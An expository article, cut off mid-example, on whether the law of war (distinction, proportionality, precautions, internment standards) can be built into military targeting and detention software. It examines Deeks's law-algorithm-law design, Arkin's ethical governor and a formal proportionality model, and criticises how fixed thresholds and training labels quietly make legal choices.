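# Building the law of war into military algorithms, and whether humans must still review targeting and detention decisions

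## What does the law require before someone is attacked or detained?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and limits whom armed forces may attack or detain. Armed forces now use software to help pick targets, and they could use it to assess detainees. Can programmers build the legal limits into that software, and must a human still make or check the legal decision?

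Most of the relevant law is in treaties. The main rules on detention are in the Third and Fourth Geneva Conventions of 1949. The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which chiefly covers wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes its text as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Not every state has joined the Protocol. Pocar's list, which dates from 2001, includes the United States, Israel and Iran among the states that had not ratified it. Much of the Protocol's content still binds such states as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory.

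### Attack

The first requirement is distinction. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bars attacks on civilians, who keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Soldiers may therefore shoot a farmer while he is planting a roadside bomb. It is less clear whether they may shoot him at home a week later, because lawyers disagree about when direct participation begins and ends, especially for people who fight repeatedly.

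Article 52 sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge can pass this test on the day an enemy column needs to cross it and fail a week later, when the front has moved. Because an object's status can change in this way, a list of lawful targets becomes outdated.

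Under Article 50, the Protocol also requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar but narrower presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Neither article sets out how much doubt triggers the presumption, which matters a good deal once a machine expresses uncertainty as a number.

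An attack on a legitimate military target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm here means deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these. The Protocol sets no ratio between harm and advantage, so no fixed number of civilian deaths is lawful or unlawful in itself. A toll that would be excessive for destroying one lorry might not be for destroying a headquarters.

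Article 57 then adds precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one. They must choose weapons and tactics so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and must pick the least dangerous target where several would bring a similar advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, somebody has to cancel or suspend the attack. These duties are separate from proportionality: a commander who could feasibly use a smaller bomb to the same effect, sparing several lives, breaches Article 57 by using the larger one even if the deaths would not have been excessive. (Lawyers dispute whether the phrase "those who plan or decide" requires a human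 being.)

What the law requires depends largely on which precautions are "feasible." An ICRC glossary lists, among the considerations for judging this, the available alternatives and the need to keep certain weapons for later targets that matter more or that put civilians at greater risk. The best precaution for one strike therefore depends partly on strikes that nobody has planned yet.

### What the commander could have known

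These articles refer to harm that "may be expected" and advantage that is "anticipated", so lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker knew, or should have found out, when deciding to launch it. A strike that kills a family may be lawful if nobody could have discovered they were there. If the attacker expected excessive deaths, the strike may be unlawful even if by luck it kills no one.

The idea is older than the Protocol. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway. Rendulic had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were in close pursuit, but the judges assessed his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him.

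Later courts have required more than an honest belief. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the "reasonable commander" standard. In 2000, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had proposed a similar measure, the "reasonable military commander". Its members thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to put the same values on military advantage and civilian injury. They also conceded that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases.

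The standard allows more than one lawful answer, so a commander whose decision differs from the software's output is not necessarily wrong. Nor can engineers tell from the casualty count of a past strike whether it was lawful. To build a set of correct answers from past attacks, they would need a record of what the commander had seen and could have checked beforehand.

### Detention

The law of detention classifies people by status before it addresses whether they pose a threat. Combatants captured in a war between states become prisoners of war under the Third Geneva Convention. The captor may hold them until active hostilities end, without showing that any individual is dangerous. The ICRC's *Internment in Armed Conflict* (2014) explains that prisoners of war are considered a threat because of their status, so their internment does not require review while the fighting lasts. *GC IV*, a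 post on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that many of them even have a duty under their own country's law to try to rejoin their forces.

Under Article 5 of the Third Convention, if it is unclear whether someone who has committed a belligerent act and fallen into enemy hands qualifies as a prisoner of war, the Convention protects that person until a "competent tribunal" has determined their status. According to the ICRC, the tribunal is meant to operate in or near the combat zone, need not be a court, and decides only status. Article 45 of Additional Protocol I strengthens the detainee's position by presuming that a person who took part in hostilities is a prisoner of war if he claims that status, if he appears entitled to it, or if his own side claims it for him.

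The Fourth Geneva Convention governs the security detention of civilians, which the treaties call internment. It means holding a person without criminal charge because of the threat he or she poses. In its own territory, a state may intern a protected civilian under Article 42 only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". In occupied territory, Article 78 allows internment only for "imperative reasons of security". Orkin (2024), in *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention*, finds that both standards require the person to pose a security threat that milder measures, such as a duty to report to the police, would not contain.

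The drafters did not list the conduct that meets this standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal, in a passage Orkin quotes, required "serious and legitimate reasons" to think that the civilian may seriously harm the state's security by acts such as sabotage or espionage. Direct participation in hostilities would suffice. A post on EJIL: Talk! says that gathering operational intelligence, training people for a specific operation or financing one might also suffice, and that a complete list is probably impossible.

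Case law has further narrowed the grounds for internment. Teferra (2016), in *National security and the right to liberty in armed conflict*, draws on a series of Israeli Supreme Court judgments, among them *Ajuri*, about Palestinians whom a military commander had ordered to live elsewhere. The court required clear and convincing evidence, though not necessarily evidence that a criminal court would admit, of a reasonable possibility that the person would present a real danger. The danger must come from that person. A tenuous link to an armed organisation is not enough, and a state may not intern someone to deter others, to gain a bargaining chip or merely to extract intelligence. Internment is also not a punishment. Whoever orders it is predicting what one person may do next, and past attacks count only as evidence for that prediction.

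It is now settled that the forecast must concern one individual, but this was less clear in 1949. Orkin recounts that the drafters rejected a proposal to require an individual determination at the outset because a state might urgently need to detain very large numbers of people before it could examine each case. But courts and military manuals have since interpreted the Convention as requiring a case-by-case decision, and the ICRC agrees. States can still face the same urgent need, which is an obvious reason to want a machine to sort the cases.

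The Convention also requires states to review internment after the initial decision. Under Article 43, an internee in the state's own territory can have a court or administrative board reconsider the internment as soon as possible, and the court or board must then review the case at least twice a year. In occupied territory, Article 78 gives internees a right to appeal, requires the authorities to decide appeals "with the least possible delay", and provides for periodic review, if possible every six months. The detaining state must release internees as soon as the reasons for internment cease. The ICRC's 2005 guidelines, based partly on law and partly on policy, add that internees should promptly learn the reasons in a language they understand, receive enough of the evidence to challenge their internment, and have an independent and impartial body review their case.

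Neither article neatly covers an army that has invaded a place but not yet occupied it. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) introduces the ICRC's updated commentary on the Convention, published the same year. In that commentary, the ICRC takes the view that some of the rules on occupation, including Article 78, already apply during the invasion. States have not yet generally accepted this view.

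The rules described so far apply to wars between states, but most armed conflicts today involve armed groups instead. The protections against attack are mostly very similar in both kinds of conflict, as the ICRC notes in its online casebook, but the protections for people in enemy hands differ substantially. The Strategist's *Filling the void* counts more than 175 provisions on detention in the Geneva Conventions for wars between states and finds no comparable regime for conflicts with armed groups. The treaty rules for those conflicts, chiefly Article 3 common to the four Conventions and Additional Protocol II, require humane treatment but do not provide grounds for internment or a procedure for reviewing it. Captured fighters also have no prisoner-of-war status.

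Lawyers disagree about whether IHL authorises internment in these conflicts. The ICRC holds that it contains an inherent power to intern, but an English High Court judge rejected that view in 2014. Teferra rejects the usual argument for the power, that a treaty which regulates internment must permit it, because IHL also regulates warfare without authorising anyone to go to war. Teferra nevertheless finds a basis for states, though not for armed groups, in customary law and in an article of Additional Protocol II on the defence of national unity. On either view, the grounds and procedure for internment must come from domestic law, an agreement with the host state, or the force's own standard operating procedures. As a matter of policy, the ICRC urges "imperative reasons of security" as the ground everywhere. A programmer encoding the legal test for detention in such a conflict would first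 need to know which operation the software was for.

### Facts to check and judgements to make

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, depends on a fact that someone can check, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", requires evaluating the whole situation. IHL contains both, often in the same article.

The protection of a marked hospital is about as close to a pure rule as the law of targeting gets. Under Article 12 of Additional Protocol I, medical units "shall not be the object of attack", and Article 18 requires the parties to try to make them recognisable with the distinctive emblem, such as a red cross or red crescent. An officer can look for the emblem or consult a list of coordinates, but neither check is conclusive. A hospital missing from the list is still protected, because the enemy must spare it even if no one has notified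 them of its location. A civilian hospital loses its protection if someone uses it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian function, but only after a warning has gone unheeded. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* treats storing weapons for the fighting or firing from the windows as such an act. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, sentries at the gate, wounded fighters in the beds and rifles just taken from those fighters do not count as harmful acts. A camera could show armed men at the hospital in any of these cases, so their presence alone does not establish that it has lost its protection.

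"Excessive" and "imperative" are standards through and through. The difference shows up in quite ordinary cases.

Suppose an intelligence officer reports that enemy forces keep rockets in the basement of a two-storey house. Drone video shows men carrying long crates inside at night. A family seems to live upstairs, and a clinic with a red cross on its roof stands 200 metres down the road. Planners can mark the clinic on the map and check that no weapon they are considering would reach it. Because the house is a dwelling, the attacker must presume that it is not in military use unless the evidence removes the doubt. Whether the crates hold rockets is a matter of fact, and Article 57 obliges the planners to do what they feasibly can to find out, perhaps by watching for another night. They can better predict how many people a given bomb would kill if they learn when the family goes out. More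 video cannot settle whether three expected deaths would be excessive, because that requires weighing the deaths against the rockets' military value.

Suppose soldiers in occupied territory stop a man at a checkpoint. He wears no uniform and does not claim to be a prisoner of war. His phone contains the number of a known bomb-maker, and he is carrying more cash than a labourer earns in a year. These facts are easy to record, but he could be the bomb-maker's courier or a cousin who has just sold a tractor. The authorities must decide whether he poses a serious threat, whether weekly visits to a police station would contain it, and whether any remaining need to lock him up is "imperative". If they intern him, the date of his next six-monthly review can be calculated automatically, but whether he is still dangerous on that date cannot.

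### The machines in question

A programmer could write the clinic's protection into software as an instruction to reject any strike whose blast radius reaches its coordinates. Nobody knows how to write comparable instructions for recognising a rocket crate in grainy video, so engineers use a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories and is adjusted using examples. People first label many thousands of images, say as "rocket launcher" or "lorry". A training procedure then gradually changes the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The finished classifier can sort images that nobody has labelled, but its accuracy depends largely on how closely they resemble the training images.

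The classifier typically gives each prediction a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct. If the scores are accurate, about nine in ten of the predictions scored 0.9 will be correct. Engineers have to test this, and the scores may be accurate for summer footage from one country but not for winter footage from another. Someone must also choose a threshold above which the system raises a flag. Lowering it catches more real fighters or launchers but also produces more false positives, such as civilians labelled as fighters.

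Even a classifier with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when fighters are rare. Suppose a district has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are fighters. A classifier that flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians will produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. Only about 15 percent of the people it flags are fighters, so a commander who attacked someone based on the flag alone would struggle to justify the attack under Article 50.

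How the armed forces use the classifier matters as much as its accuracy. In a decision-support system, the software gives predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. It might highlight the house with the crates on an officer's screen, or show a review board a number for how dangerous the man from the checkpoint is likely to be. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The same classifier, mounted on a drone, could recognise a launcher and trigger the attack. IHL covers both systems because existing law applies to new technology. Just Security cites the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons for that principle. With the drone, any human judgement about whether the expected deaths are excessive has to come before launch, when nobody may yet know which launcher it will find or who will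 be standing next to it.

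## What would it mean to build the law into an algorithm?

Suppose an army is fighting in a city where the enemy assembles small attack drones in garages and back rooms. The army wants software to find these workshops from aerial video, radio intercepts and delivery records. A workshop is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Engineers could build this two-part test into the software in at least three ways, which differ mainly in who or what applies the test.

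With encoded law, programmers write the test as explicit instructions and the software itself reaches the legal conclusion. An instruction might permit an attack if a classifier labels a building a workshop, the building lies inside a set area and no hospital is within 300 metres. Researchers have built working rule-based systems of this general kind. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a mission plan and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) into clauses that a control layer checks before a machine acts. The clauses can limit a mission's area, period and target classes. The control layer blocks any action outside those limits or refers it to a named commander.

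Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own architecture. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Areas and times are also the easy limits to encode. A drone can compare its position with a boundary exactly, but it must rely on a classifier to identify the building below as a "drone workshop", and no list of areas, times and classes can determine whether the expected deaths would be excessive.

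Engineers could instead train a model on past legal decisions. They would label the file of each proposed strike "approved" or "refused", according to what the military lawyers decided, and train the model to predict the label for new files. This is attractive because nobody would have to define "excessive". But the model would predict what those lawyers would have decided, including their mistakes. If an overworked legal office approved nearly everything one month, training would treat that month's approvals as correct. The labels also leave out the reasons for each decision. One lawyer may have refused a strike because the target was a school, and another because a smaller bomb was available, but both files would be labeled "refused".

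A law-informed algorithm only predicts facts chosen for their legal relevance, such as whether anyone is assembling drones in a building or how many people sleep there, and a person draws the legal conclusion. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, also separate factual determinations, such as recognising a class of vehicle, from legal ones, such as finding that the vehicle is a military objective. They think armed forces may delegate either kind to a machine where no rule forbids it. The people in charge keep the same legal duties in both cases.

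### Law, algorithm, law

The American law professor Ashley Deeks argued for the law-informed design in her chapter *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). She accepts that abstract, context-dependent legal concepts are very hard to translate into code, and asks what armies could gain without fully translating them. Her summary of the chapter, published by the Lieber Institute under the same title (2022), divides the work into three phases.

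Lawyers and programmers first identify the IHL rules relevant to the operation and the features, or measurable facts, that matter most to the prediction. For an algorithm that predicts whether someone poses an imperative threat to security, Deeks's examples include known hostile actions, age, past detentions, links to armed groups, past employment, tribal relationships and communications networks. Programmers then work with lawyers and military operators to code those features, and train the model on past cases. Deeks suggests keeping the model narrow and displaying only high-confidence recommendations. Finally, the model produces a prediction with a confidence score. A military lawyer judges whether the person or object meets the legal test and advises the commander.

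Deeks calls this sequence "law-algorithm-law". The team picks the features with the legal rule in mind, and the lawyer applies the rule to the model's prediction afterwards. The model itself need not contain any law.

She supports the idea with two civilian comparisons. TurboTax, an American program for filling in tax returns, produces reliable conclusions about what a user owes. When deciding on bail, parole and sentences, judges use algorithms that predict how dangerous a defendant is. The tax program is an example of encoded law, but it works under favourable conditions because tax statutes state many of their tests as amounts and dates, and the taxpayer types in the facts. The owner of a drone workshop will not supply the facts for a targeting decision in this way.

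The bail tools are closer to what Deeks proposes, since a judge still decides. But they draw on convictions, which courts have tested. Deeks warned in 2019 that an army's records of who was a "threat" are less likely to have been tested as rigorously. The ICRC's *Outsourcing humanity* (2025) repeats her warning against carrying such tools from criminal justice into war.

Deeks writes that keeping lawyers in the sequence is the most prudent course "at least until war becomes 'hyperwar'", meaning combat so fast that people cannot take part in individual decisions. *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, an article from the US Air Force's legal branch, the JAG Corps, likewise predicts that human legal advisers will struggle to keep up, and urges them to adopt AI.

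This is a large concession. Speed explains why an army might drop the last step, but it doesn't show that the army could do so lawfully. If the lawyer is there because a standard such as "excessive" needs human judgement, faster combat doesn't remove that need. If the lawyer is there only because current machines make too many mistakes, the army has to wait for a better machine, however fast combat becomes.

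### The drone workshop, phase by phase

In the first phase, the army's lawyers have to turn "effective contribution to military action" into something that sensors can detect. They choose to look for places where people build or repair drones for the enemy, using features such as night deliveries of motors and batteries, radio signals typical of drone testing, and visits by known fighters. These are already legal choices. Counting visits, for example, treats association as evidence of military use, even though fighters also visit civilian businesses such as barbershops. If nobody includes a feature for whether a family lives upstairs, the lawyer will not be able to tell from the output that the presumption protecting dwellings may apply.

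For the second phase, the army has records of 600 buildings that soldiers searched over the past year. The soldiers found drone parts in 150 of them. Enemy units were assembling attack drones in 90 of those, and the other 60 were repair shops whose customers included fighters, farmers and wedding photographers.

Somebody must now label the 60 shops. Does a man who mends a fighter's drone on Tuesday and a farmer's on Wednesday make an effective contribution to military action? Lawyers could argue about it for an afternoon. A contractor with a spreadsheet can settle it in a moment by entering "workshop", after which 40 percent of the positive examples are repair shops. Training will then produce a model that flags repair shops with high confidence, because by its labels they are correct answers. (The sample has another defect. Soldiers searched those 600 buildings because they already suspected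 them, so the scores may be unreliable for ordinary streets.)

In the third phase a lawyer receives an address with the note "workshop, 0.93". If the scores are accurate, the contractor would have labelled about 93 in 100 such buildings as workshops, but that does not mean 93 in 100 are lawful targets. The lawyer can still ask what is happening in the building today, who lives there and what its destruction would achieve. But she will not know to ask about repair shops unless someone has told her how the contractor used the label. A simple remedy is to label assembly and repair separately and show her which one the model has predicted.

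Deeks's advice to display only high-confidence recommendations is useful for proposed targets, because it screens out weak guesses before they reach the lawyer. Applying the same filter to signs of civilians would be dangerous, because the lawyer needs to know if there is even a 30 percent chance that the shape at the window is a child.

Criminal justice raises the same problem in peacetime. In *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, Yeung and Harkens (2023) examine how design choices that look merely technical can create constitutional dangers.

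### Are the claimed benefits real?

Deeks expects such algorithms to improve the speed and accuracy of targeting and detention decisions. Sari and Evans provide some evidence on speed, reporting that the Maven Smart System, an American military AI platform, enabled US forces to significantly increase the volume and tempo of their operations in Iran. That increase does not show whether the extra strikes were lawful.

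They also point out that a commander may rely on a system's recommendation only with good reason to believe that the system meets the legal standard for verifying targets. Without that assurance, the staff must collect and reassess the intelligence themselves. Targeting then slows to human speed, which leaves the army with little apparent reason to buy the system.

This objection is serious for an opaque program that recommends strikes, but less so for a narrow one that predicts facts. Sari and Evans allow commanders to rely on other people's testing and to delegate a limited task, such as estimating how many civilians an attack would affect, while judging the rest themselves. If testers have measured the workshop detector's error rate in that city, the lawyer needs to examine only one building rather than watch a thousand hours of video. The detector therefore saves time mainly in searching,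 while deciding remains slow, especially where proportionality is at issue. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports Taylor Woodcock's conclusion that decision-support systems at that time could not make the value judgements proportionality requires.

Deeks also expects earlier agreement on the law. To build the algorithm, officials must decide which bodies of law apply and which factors count. They can do this before anyone uses the system in the field, so government departments other than Defense may help decide.

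The British experience is less encouraging. Sari and Evans found that the Ministry of Defence's guidance on military AI gives almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law. Start-ups typically build their products with private money and look for government contracts afterwards, and no international rule obliges them to design only what an army could lawfully use. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare under its Article 36, but by the time they review a finished product, a redesign may be expensive. The review may also not cover advisory software, since Sari and Evans argue that a system which only informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. Officials can use a software project to settle how the law applies, but they can easily accept a supplier's default settings instead.

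The third benefit Deeks claims is easier auditing, but how much easier depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the army has kept the input data and the exact version of the model, an investigator can usually run it again and confirm that the building scored 0.93, which is impossible with a tired officer's hunch. Explaining why the building got that score is harder. Writing about decisions to go to war, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) suggest in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* that machine learning may leave a state unable to explain what it did, or that a program designed to explain its recommendations may help the state to do so.

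Secrecy makes matters worse. Deeks's *Predicting Enemies* describes a "double black box", in which a military operation already subject to little outside oversight relies on predictions that even the people running it struggle to explain. Even a perfect log of the model's output would omit the last step of law-algorithm-law unless the lawyer wrote down her reasons.

### Who makes the law when software makes it precise?

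Another benefit, according to Deeks, is that putting numbers on features and confidence may force armies to state what drives the decisions they make without computers. Vestner (2024) goes further in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a working paper of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He argues that "mechanisation", the growing dependence of targeting on data and algorithms, leads to "objectivisation", because states must convert the qualitative parts of the law into exact parameters to use the software. A standard of statistical certainty is then likely to replace that of the reasonable commander.

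Doubt is Vestner's clearest example. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the civilian presumptions, so an army using AI has to pick a figure. He suggests that it might treat 80 percent certainty as the absence of doubt. It might also class a precaution as not feasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm is below 20 percent and it conflicts sharply with military constraints. Both figures are illustrations, but he insists that the certainty required to rule out doubt must never be lower than 50 percent, because the uncertainty would then exceed the certainty.

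If an army attacked 100 people, each accurately scored as having a 0.8 probability of being a lawful target, it should expect 20 of them to be civilians. Many lawyers would say that such a score leaves doubt about each person's status. Sari and Evans note that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The required level also varies, because a headquarters with time to plan a strike can find out more than a patrol caught in an ambush. The programmers would need a different threshold for each kind of situation, and they cannot list every situation in advance.

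Converting a legal rule into an algorithm sometimes replaces the legal question with another one. A wounded soldier's protection depends partly on whether he has given up fighting. Vestner expects AI systems either to disregard such intentions or to infer them from observable behaviour. A system that inferred them would be applying a rule about the soldier's behaviour instead of his intentions.

When a programmer sets a threshold of 0.8, the number is formally one state's policy for applying the law, not law itself, and a court could find it too low. But few strikes come before a court, so the person who sets the threshold may in practice decide thousands of cases. Vestner thinks it more plausible that such numbers will spread to human decisions than that they will apply only to machines, since an organisation finds it simpler to use one set of definitions. If allies adopt common figures,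 the law itself may become more definite.

That last step is doubtful. Vestner concedes that states may prefer vague law because it leaves them room for manoeuvre, and other governments cannot accept or protest against a threshold that is kept secret. A state can, however, control who chooses the figure on its behalf. Sari and Evans want the British ministry to settle its own reading of the law and communicate it to companies early in development, which would at least take the choice away from contractors.

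### Venkatasubramanian's objection

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian (2019), in *Structural disconnects between algorithmic decision making and the law*, doubts that better data or better models can reconcile computer science with the law. Part of his argument is that the rules on detainees prescribe steps for the authorities to follow, and following them is itself a kind of fairness. Computer scientists instead judge a model by whether its outputs match examples that somebody has labelled as right. He calls this circular in one sense but sees no practical alternative, because training involves too many tiny choices for anyone to assess the fairness of each.

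Such tests cannot show how a program reached its answers. He points out that cryptographers can take two programs that produce identical outputs by different methods and disguise them so that nobody can tell them apart. If the method matters legally, engineers must freeze the software or audit it continually, and they typically do neither.

IHL largely supports his view. A system's high hit rate does not prove that a commander did everything feasible to verify a particular target. Sari and Evans agree that even a system capable of verifying targets would not by itself fulfil the commander's duty, because the commander must also consider other reasonably available information.

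Deeks's design offers a partial answer. Whether people were assembling drones in a garage is a question of fact, so the model's answers can sensibly be checked against what soldiers found there. The lawyer and the commander can still carry out the steps the law prescribes. But this answer holds only while the labels record facts. Once "workshop" covers the repair shops, whoever labels the training data is making part of the legal decision without a prescribed procedure.

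Venkatasubramanian also objects that terms such as "excessive" may be vague on purpose, because vagueness leaves room for context and allows people to contest a commander's decision later. A model needs exact labels, which can hardly exist for such terms. He fears "illusory precision", in which programmers make arbitrary exact choices, the army describes the finished system as compliant with the law, and nobody can later find those choices to challenge them. *Legal theory and theoretical CS*, a response from the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, largely agrees with him. It holds that legal certainty means being able to reasonably foresee how the law will apply and to argue about it, so a definition that prevents argument would not provide legal certainty, however accurate its predictions.

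But a vague standard can also hide choices. A commander who privately tolerates a one-in-three chance of killing a civilian never has to write the figure down, whereas anyone who can read a threshold of 0.8 can criticize it as too low. Deeks makes a related point about judges, many of whom use their own "algorithms" based on their experience of earlier defendants. The harm in Venkatasubramanian's scenario comes from concealing the choice, which an army could fix by publishing it. Armies have a reason not to, since an enemy who knew the threshold and the features could try to stay just below the threshold.

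His point about labels is also dated, because he was writing about models that engineers train on labelled examples. A language model can take an instruction in ordinary words, such as "reject the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive", and return an answer with reasons, without anyone having put a number on "excessive". Somebody still has to decide whether its answers are good enough to use, and two reasonable commanders would disagree about its answers in close cases.

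## How have researchers written the law of targeting as explicit rules?

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made an early attempt to encode the law of war for weapons, with funding from the US Army Research Office. His team called the result an "ethical governor".

### The ethical governor

The governor is named after the one on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. In Arkin's design, the governor checks every lethal action that the robot's ordinary control software proposes before the command reaches the weapons. It can block the attack, or change the weapon and release point to reduce the harm, but it cannot start an attack itself.

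Its rules are either prohibitions, which describe situations in which the robot must not fire, or obligations, which describe situations in which its orders require it to fire. Prohibitions taken from the law of war carry over from one mission to the next, and changing them requires special permission. The rules of engagement can change with each mission.

For each proposed attack, the governor checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty to meet a threshold set before the mission. It then compares every active prohibition with the robot's information about the scene, and a single match stops the attack. If none matches, the robot may fire only if at least one obligation applies. This is stricter than IHL, which permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

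The last check concerns collateral damage. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for release points that would work. It discards those that break a prohibition and looks among the rest for the one that would do the least harm. If that harm is still too great for a target of this importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes this check, it does not fire.

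A small table defined "too great" using five levels of military necessity and four of collateral damage. The robot was allowed to cause no collateral damage for a target at level 1, low damage at level 2, and medium damage at levels 3 and 4. At level 5 it was allowed to cause high damage, the top category, so no amount of civilian harm would have stopped an attack on the most important targets. The proportionality rule makes no such exception. Arkin's team said it had invented the values for the demonstration, but any army using this design would have to set values for the same table.

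The team tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted attack area. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might not have spared the people in the taxi.

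The cemetery rule shows how easily encoding changes the law. As described in words, the rule prohibited attacks on cultural property, but its logical form blocked any attack on a target near a landmark. IHL does not forbid every attack on soldiers near a monument. A stricter rule may be good policy, but the officers using the system should know that the law does not require it.

In both scenarios the simulator gave the governor its facts. It correctly identified the soldiers, the map showed every building, and the team had made up the blast radii. The researchers openly assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately enough. The simulations therefore showed that the rules worked as written when the inputs were right. The conclusion of Arkin's first long report on the project calls its steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (reproduced in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics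 of Autonomous Military Robots*). Arkin later told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the work, because researchers on such projects get little or no feedback after handing it in.

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, Nallur (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin's governor produced an answer only by looking it up in a table.

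### The commander's targeting cycle as a chain of tests

A more recent model starts from the procedure that commanders already follow. It appears in a 2022 workshop paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, and in a fuller article by Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. The three researchers object that Arkin focused more on morality than on law and had no way of connecting the rules to machine learning.

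Their model follows the six steps of NATO's targeting cycle:

1. **Goal analysis.** The commander decides what the operation should achieve. In the model, the goals become minimum scores that an attack must reach.
2. **Target analysis.** The system lists possible attacks, removes those aimed at protected people or objects, and predicts the results of the others.
3. **Capability analysis.** It compares weapons and methods, applies the tests for proportionality and for minimising harm, and removes any option that uses a forbidden weapon.
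4. **Capability assignment.** It ranks the options that have passed every test by military advantage.
5. **Execution.** It keeps repeating the tests, because the facts may change before the attack.
6. **Assessment.** The military examines what happened, including any violations, for which it needs records.

The software doesn't have to copy this order exactly, and it can run the legal tests in parallel. Most of them use two numbers for each option: the expected military advantage (MA) and the expected incidental harm to civilians (IH). Kwik and colleagues write three tests in this form:

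- **Choice of target, from Article 57(3):** if two targets offer about the same MA, choose the one with the lower IH.
- **Proportionality:** an option is lawful only if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the ratio above which the harm becomes excessive.
- **Minimisation of harm:** choose the option with the lowest IH / MA.

Since nobody knows the results of an attack in advance, the later article uses expected values. The system multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of killing five civilians and will otherwise kill none, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5.

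Distinction gets much less attention. The article includes a function that removes attacks on civilians, civilian objects and fighters who can no longer fight, but takes it as "granted". Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a real one would need sophisticated recognition software. They expect this to be feasible soon for some tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, but much harder for recognising direct participation in hostilities. Advance warnings get even less attention. The workshop paper mentions the duty to give them, but neither list of software modules includes one for doing so.

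A formula can calculate the MA and IH scores from, for example, the weapon's characteristics and the number of civilians nearby. Alternatively, people can score many possible outcomes, and engineers can train a model to predict the scores people would give. Everyone agrees that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside.

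For this reason the researchers divide the system in two. A "cognitive" part recognises objects, predicts results and assigns scores, and it may use neural networks that nobody can fully explain. A "reasoning" part applies the legal tests as explicit formulas. The researchers defend the opacity of the cognitive part by pointing out that human commanders could not explain exactly how much weight they gave to each additional death either. But a commander can at least answer questions about the judgement, and a court can ask whether it was reasonable. If annotators gave the museum a score of 7 three years earlier, the court would have to question those annotators, who knew nothing about this attack.

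The workshop paper calls the design deliberately optimistic because it puts every legal test into one system, as though AI had taken over all of the commander's functions. A real device might do much less, such as a smart missile that only runs the proportionality test. The researchers included every test because the tests share the same inputs, and because the researchers wanted to show that the whole system is possible purely as a programming task. They make no claim about whether engineers could build each module.

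A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of the formal model. But Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is scoring the advantage and harm before the tests begin.

### One strike through the model

An invented strike shows how much the model depends on those scores. An army has found what looks like a drone workshop in a garage, and a family of four lives in the flat above. The software proposes four attacks. To keep the example simple, IH is the expected number of civilian deaths and MA is a score from 0 to 10. The commander wants an MA of at least 3, and p is 0.5.

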